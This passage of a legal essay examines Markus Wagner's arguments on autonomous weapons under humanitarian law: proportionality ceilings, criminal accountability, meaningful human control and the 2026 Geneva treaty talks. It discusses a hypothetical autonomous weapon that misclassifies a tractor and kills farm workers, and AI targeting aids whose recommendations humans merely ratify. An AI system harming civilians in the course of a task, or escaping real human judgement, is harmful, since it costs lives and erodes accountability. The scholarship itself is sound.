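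In current practice, the estimate determines how senior an officer must be to approve an attack. It cannot settle whether the attack is proportionate, so that officer compares the expected harm with the military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher think it unlikely that machines will soon make robust assessments of military advantage by themselves. They propose that people set a ceiling on civilian harm for each kind of target, and suggest that one civilian death per tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If destroying tanks in a particular phase of the war would not justify any civilian deaths, the commander does not deploy a weapon with a fixed ceiling.

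A more flexible design would let operators change the ceiling by radio during the mission. Schmitt and Thurnher expect that software could later adjust the ceiling according to rules that people had approved, raising it for a concentration of tanks or adjusting it for whether a tank was heading towards the front or away from it.

This is the kind of preset value that Wuschka says defeats the purpose of the test. Schmitt and Thurnher answer a similar criticism from Human Rights Watch by noting that the legal standard is reasonableness. The law does not require a human commander to find the one correct figure, so it should not require a programmer to do so. If commander A's and commander B's limits are both reasonable, a weapon programmed with either could comply.

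That seems right, and it greatly weakens Wagner's point that there is no single set of judgements to program. But it does not address the effects of scale. Commander A decides only about the depot in front of him, while a ceiling in software applies to every attack by every copy of the weapon until someone changes it. A ceiling set slightly too high might go unnoticed in one attack but cause many deaths over a campaign. A limit for each tank would not necessarily restrain the total either, because twenty attacks could each stay within it.

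In his 2018 article *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, Winter is more optimistic about writing the weighing into software. He compares proportionality with utilitarianism and proposes that states build on Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century methods for applying it. He suggests that states could even use the process to set a stricter standard than the law now demands. Winter concedes that the task is "fraught with difficulty" and leaves the final algorithms to policymakers, officers and programmers, who would still have to choose the weights. He also summarises the rule as requiring the gain from an attack to outweigh the harm, which is stricter than the treaty, since the treaty prohibits only excessive harm.

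### Which version of the argument survives

A commander can weigh civilian harm against military advantage himself and give the machine a limit to apply, even when he expects some civilian harm. Autonomous weapons therefore have more lawful uses than attacks on the remote targets Wagner describes, which have hardly any civilians nearby. These replies refute at least part of his broadest claim, that the weighing is too subjective for software and the weapons are therefore almost useless.

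Anyone relying on Wagner's claims about what computers can do would now have to retest them on current systems. In his 2014 article, *The dehumanization of international humanitarian law*, Wagner allows for this by again limiting lawful use to a very narrow set of situations "given current technology". He recommends that states not deploy fully autonomous systems until they have established that the weapons meet the legal requirements and have answered the ethical and political questions.

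Wagner's point about judging in advance is his most convincing. A person who weighs an attack beforehand can consider only what he can foresee. That may be enough for a short mission against radars in an area he knows well, but it is much less likely to be enough for a weapon that searches for targets in a city for hours, while the value of a target and the number of people near it keep changing. *Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), an article in the *Journal of International Humanitarian Legal Studies*, reaches the compatible conclusion that these weapons cannot make proportionality assessments at the operational or strategic level on their own. At those levels, the value of a single target depends on the rest of the campaign, which the weapon's sensors do not show.

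Article 57(2)(b) makes the problem of foresight worse, because it requires an attacker to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. Crootof's test judges whether the use was lawful given what the commander knew at deployment, so it does not cover this later duty. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell, but the shell lands within minutes, so there is little time for anything to change. A commander who releases a weapon for several hours needs either a way to stop it or software that can recognise when to stop.

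## Responsibility, later citations and the law today

If an autonomous weapon kills people nobody meant it to attack, a court may have to decide who, if anyone, committed a crime. Wagner touched on this problem in 2012 and discussed it at length in 2014. That discussion is his largest addition to his argument about distinction and proportionality.

### Wagner's writings after 2011

In the notes to his 2012 paper for the American Society of International Law, Wagner covers the modes of operation and the two principles, then turns to the ethics of robot soldiers. He cites Arkin's book, an army report on the mental health of American troops in Iraq, and an article on whether it is immoral to punish "the heedless and clueless". The Society published the paper under the heading "Humanizing Conflict". That same spring, Wagner was already using the opposite word in the title of a conference talk,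 announced in We Robot's *Markus Wagner on “The Dehumanization of International Humanitarian Law”* (2012).

Wagner's 2012 chapter discusses responsibility in a single paragraph. He names four parties who might be responsible: the programmer, the decision-makers who let the military use such weapons, the commanding officers, and the soldiers who deploy them. He says that somebody must settle the question but does not examine each possibility. He ends the chapter by asking whether anyone should allow such systems to kill people in the first place.

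The 2014 article, in the *Vanderbilt Journal of Transnational Law*, is much longer. Wagner added a section on criminal responsibility and separate parts on ethics and politics, because he thought writers on the ethics of these weapons had often ignored the law.

Five years later, Wagner (2019) reviewed a book edited by the lawyer Bill Boothby in *How Law and Autonomy (Should) Interact in War and Peace*, a post for the blog Opinio Juris. Boothby thought that offensive autonomous weapons were unlikely to be able to apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions for the time being, but that they might one day. Wagner calls this position sensible and agrees with Boothby that existing weapons law should decide whether a new weapon is lawful. He is less happy that Boothby likes California's approach to driverless cars, which is to find out what the technology can do and then decide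 whether it is acceptable. With weapons, Wagner warns, it may be hard "to put the genie back in the bottle". His main complaint is that Boothby says too little about responsibility.

### Who could be convicted?

Wagner begins his 2014 account by observing that courts in the past usually punished the people who fought or stood guard at the front, even if they had little power, while those who had designed the system escaped punishment. The Nuremberg and Tokyo trials changed this somewhat, but he thinks the pattern persists.

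He then sets aside some easier cases. Any weapon can malfunction, and an enemy can tamper with one. A weapon that went against specific directions would be illegal to use anyway. Wagner is interested in a weapon that works as built but whose code leads to a result nobody foresaw.

In a hypothetical case, an army releases an autonomous weapon over a valley for three hours to destroy armoured vehicles. The weapon classifies a tractor and its trailer as an armoured vehicle and kills the farm workers riding in the trailer, although it has followed its code and nobody wanted to kill them.

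The weapon itself is poorly suited to prosecution because it lacks the moral agency that most legal systems require for criminal guilt. Wagner also doubts that a machine could ever suffer from a punishment. The army could switch it off, but every other weapon with the same code would still have the fault, and he thinks an army is unlikely to shut down the whole fleet because of the cost.

A programmer who had intended the deaths would be guilty. Without intent, Wagner says, a case against the programmer would have to rest on negligence, which the weapon's autonomy makes hard to prove. The weapon is supposed to make discretionary decisions in changing conditions, so even a careful programmer cannot predict everything it will do. Code from different origins may interact in unexpected ways, and the same code may behave differently with a different sensor. Wagner considers a conviction difficult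 but not impossible. If the weapon also learns from its own past behaviour, he would find negligence only where the designers had supervised its development carelessly. The statute of the International Criminal Court also normally requires intent and knowledge, so a careless programmer would rarely be guilty of a war crime.

The procurement official may have approved the weapon years earlier, knowing nothing about the valley. A prosecutor would look for the Article 36 review, and might have a case if the reviewers had warned that the weapon confused farm machinery with armoured vehicles and the official had bought it anyway. But an official with a favourable review could say he had no reason to suspect a fault, and Wagner noted in 2019 that lawyers have long doubted how effective these reviews are.

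In the 2014 article, Wagner calls the officers who set the parameters of an engagement a "natural starting point" for assigning responsibility, because autonomous weapons are military tools. He distinguishes direct responsibility, for an officer's own part in a violation, from command responsibility, for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates. Command responsibility fits the tractor case badly because it presupposes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a weapon without a guilty mind cannot commit one.

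Direct responsibility depends partly on what kind of thing the weapon is. Hughes (2020) observes in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control* that autonomous weapons act as both weapons and fighters, while the existing rules assume that humans apply them. *War Torts*, a law review article on accountability for autonomous weapons, considers what happens if the law treats them as ordinary weapons. The person who deploys one is then liable only if she intended civilian harm, or foresaw that it was reasonably likely and used the weapon anyway. A commander might meet that test if he knew that farmers were harvesting in the valley, but would not if his intelligence officers had told him it was empty.

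The same test applies to the soldier who launches the weapon, and she probably knows less than her commander. Even a copy of the code would be of little use to her, since Wagner wrote in 2019 that technicians at the front would almost certainly be unable to understand it. She might be guilty if she had seen the tractor on a screen before the launch and said nothing.

Wagner calls this "organized irresponsibility". Many people contribute to the killing, and each can plausibly blame someone else. He proposes determining who is responsible for these weapons, and in what circumstances, before any army deploys them.

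A Pentagon directive partly addresses this by requiring those who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to use appropriate care and obey the law of war. Wagner calls the approach laudable but objects that an operator cannot fully predict what an autonomous system will do. He adds that a fully predictable system would arguably not be autonomous.

That makes predictability sound all or nothing. A commander may not know which vehicle the weapon will attack, but still know that it will attack only in this valley and only for three hours. If tests had shown that it mistook one tractor in twenty for an armoured vehicle, and he had read the results, he would have foreseen the danger even though he couldn't have known who the victims would be. Whether that is enough to convict him depends on how far a court accepts recklessness in place of intent, a problem prosecutors also face in cases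 involving other weapons.

### Do soldiers leave the same gap?

Heller denies that the gap is unique to machines. Soldiers also kill civilians by mistake, and an honest mistake is generally not a war crime. No one in the *Vincennes* crew stood trial for shooting down the Iranian airliner and killing all 290 people on board.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a reply to Heller, rejects the terms of this comparison. She disputes that autonomous weapons will target with an accuracy unprecedented among humans, and that targeting mistakes inevitably leave a gap in accountability. If she is right, the failure to prosecute soldiers for mistakes is a reason to improve the law rather than to accept the same result for machines.

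Heller's point weakens Wagner's. People went unpunished for fatal mistakes before autonomous weapons existed, and a fair comparison has to count the soldiers whom nobody prosecutes. But a soldier who misreads a tractor makes one person's error, whereas every copy of a weapon with the same code may repeat it. The people who approve the code therefore matter more than anyone in the *Vincennes* case, and they are also the hardest to hold criminally liable.

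Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, goes further than Heller and argues that AI could make accountability clearer. He points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque because fear, faulty memory and lack of time shape them. An AI-enabled system can record the information it processed and the options it rejected. In Filler's view, this audit trail supplies the evidence for holding the commander responsible rather than absolving him.

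In the tractor case, a log might show that the weapon had reported low confidence and that the commander had seen the report. That would be far better evidence than his memory. But if the log showed that everyone had acted reasonably on the information they had, there would still be no one to convict. Filler's argument helps with proving guilt, but it doesn't resolve Wagner's hardest cases, in which no individual is guilty.

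### What Wagner means by "dehumanization"

The title of the 2014 article, "The Dehumanization of International Humanitarian Law", inverts that of a 2000 article by Theodor Meron, a former president of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. According to Wagner, the international criminal tribunals of the 1990s gave Meron hope that the law was moving towards a more humane way of fighting. Wagner had warned in the 2012 chapter that autonomous weapons could undo decades of such development.

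He applies the word to distinction, proportionality and criminal responsibility. All three have relied on people to recognise civilians, weigh the expected deaths and stand trial if things go wrong. An autonomous weapon removes the person from the first two tasks and makes it harder to find someone to put on trial.

Dehumanization in this sense concerns who applies the law, whereas Meron was concerned with how humanely armies fight. If Arkin's robots ever killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, war would involve fewer humans yet be more humane. Wagner therefore needs a reason to think that removing people will also make war worse.

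Part of his reason is that widespread use of autonomous weapons may dilute personal responsibility so far that it deters people much less, both when they decide on a particular mission and when they decide whether to go to war. The other part is political. In the chapter, Wagner notes that, at least in democracies, the loss of soldiers' lives affects how long the public will support a war. Autonomous weapons could weaken that restraint considerably, though he doubts it will disappear. In the 2014 article, he concludes that these weapons are likely to make it politically easier and less risky to start or prolong a conflict.

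The political argument would still apply even if better software resolved Wagner's objections about distinction. A weapon that complied perfectly with IHL would spare a government its own casualties and the scandal of civilian deaths, so it might make war even easier politically than an error-prone one would.

### How other writers cited the 2011 article

Schmitt and Thurnher cite "Taking Humans Out of the Loop" in their second footnote, which lists three works on whether autonomous weapons are legal. The other two are a short piece by Thurnher and an essay by Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman. The footnote attributes no claim or definition to Wagner, and a similar one in Schmitt's own 2013 article is no more specific. These footnotes show that two of Wagner's main opponents knew of the article and counted it among the early legal work, but not that it influenced what either of them thought.

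Wagner cited the article twice in his 2012 paper for the American Society of International Law, first beside his taxonomy of unmanned weapons and then between a note on indiscriminate attacks and a group of works on proportionality.

Human Rights Watch made an argument close to Wagner's in November 2012. It wrote that a soldier has to understand the intentions behind a person's actions to tell a fearful civilian from a threatening combatant, and that a robot could not do this. The father in Wagner's village poses the same problem. But the similarity is not evidence of borrowing, because Sharkey, Asaro and others had been raising related doubts for years.

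*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* cites Wagner's longer 2014 article, along with four other works, for the ethical concern that these weapons might make war more abstract and dehumanized, and therefore more likely. The same passage cites a separate set of works, none of them by Wagner, on gaps in accountability. The citation of Wagner draws on the ethical and political side of the 2014 article rather than on his earlier analysis of distinction and proportionality.

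### Meaningful human control

Wagner asked what happens to IHL when no human decides on the attack. Much of the debate has since turned to how much of the decision a human must keep. The usual phrase is "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude nominal control, such as an operator pressing a button whenever a light comes on.

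Beyond that, people disagree about what "meaningful human control" requires. In the valley, the strictest reading would require a person to approve each vehicle before the weapon fired. A looser one would let the weapon choose while a person watched and could stop it. Under the loosest, it would be enough for the commander to set the type of target, the area and the three-hour limit before launch. The strictest reading prohibits any weapon that is autonomous in Wagner's sense, while the loosest permits many of them. States can therefore all endorse the phrase and still disagree about which weapons it allows.

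Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, proposes defining the phrase in terms of responsible command. The law already requires armed forces to have a command that answers for its subordinates' conduct, so this definition would tie control to a duty officers know. It would also connect Wagner's two problems, since the person who controls the weapon would also answer for it. Arendt's point about proportionality applies here too, because a commander's formal authority over a weapon with many choices does not show what he could foresee or prevent.

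AI targeting aids such as Maven, which American forces used in the 2026 war with Iran, are not autonomous in Wagner's sense if a human approves each strike. But that approval may not involve any real judgement. Responsible Statecraft argues that the officer merely ratifies a recommendation "whose premises they cannot inspect". A rule that only requires a human in the loop would not prevent this.

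### Treaty talks and national policy

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so a few can block what most want. The subject of the talks, "lethal autonomous weapon systems", is also contested, and Wagner called the term somewhat unfortunate in 2019.

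*Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) lists further meetings in Geneva among the major disarmament events of autumn 2026. These meetings led up to a review conference from 16 to 20 November. Before the conference, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) described its task as deliberating on what could form the basis of a future instrument. Halfway through the conference week, Stop Killer Robots published its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

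The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces two accounts of the result, which differ in tone. According to a Swiss news report, the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, which the United States and others opposed. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome disappointing. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the talks, announced a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the use of autonomous weapons and called it a significant step forward.

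Both accounts can be accurate, because the states agreed to start drafting without committing to a binding ban. These talks have therefore produced no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons, and the general rules that Wagner examined in 2012 still govern the use of these weapons.

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted 152 to 4 in December 2023 to ask the Secretary-General for a report on autonomous weapons. A year later it voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations, which took place in New York in May 2025. These resolutions put pressure on the Geneva talks but aren't legally binding.

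The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for binding rules since 2021. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends human supervision and limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them. Under these rules, an army could not use an autonomous weapon against the people in Wagner's village, but it could still lawfully use one that attacked only tanks in an empty desert. In 2023 the committee's president and the UN Secretary-General jointly called for a treaty by 2026, a deadline that states are about to miss.

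American policy rests on the 2012 Defense Department directive that Wagner discussed, which the department revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A human need not approve every target, and the department decides what is appropriate, whereas a treaty would give other states a say.
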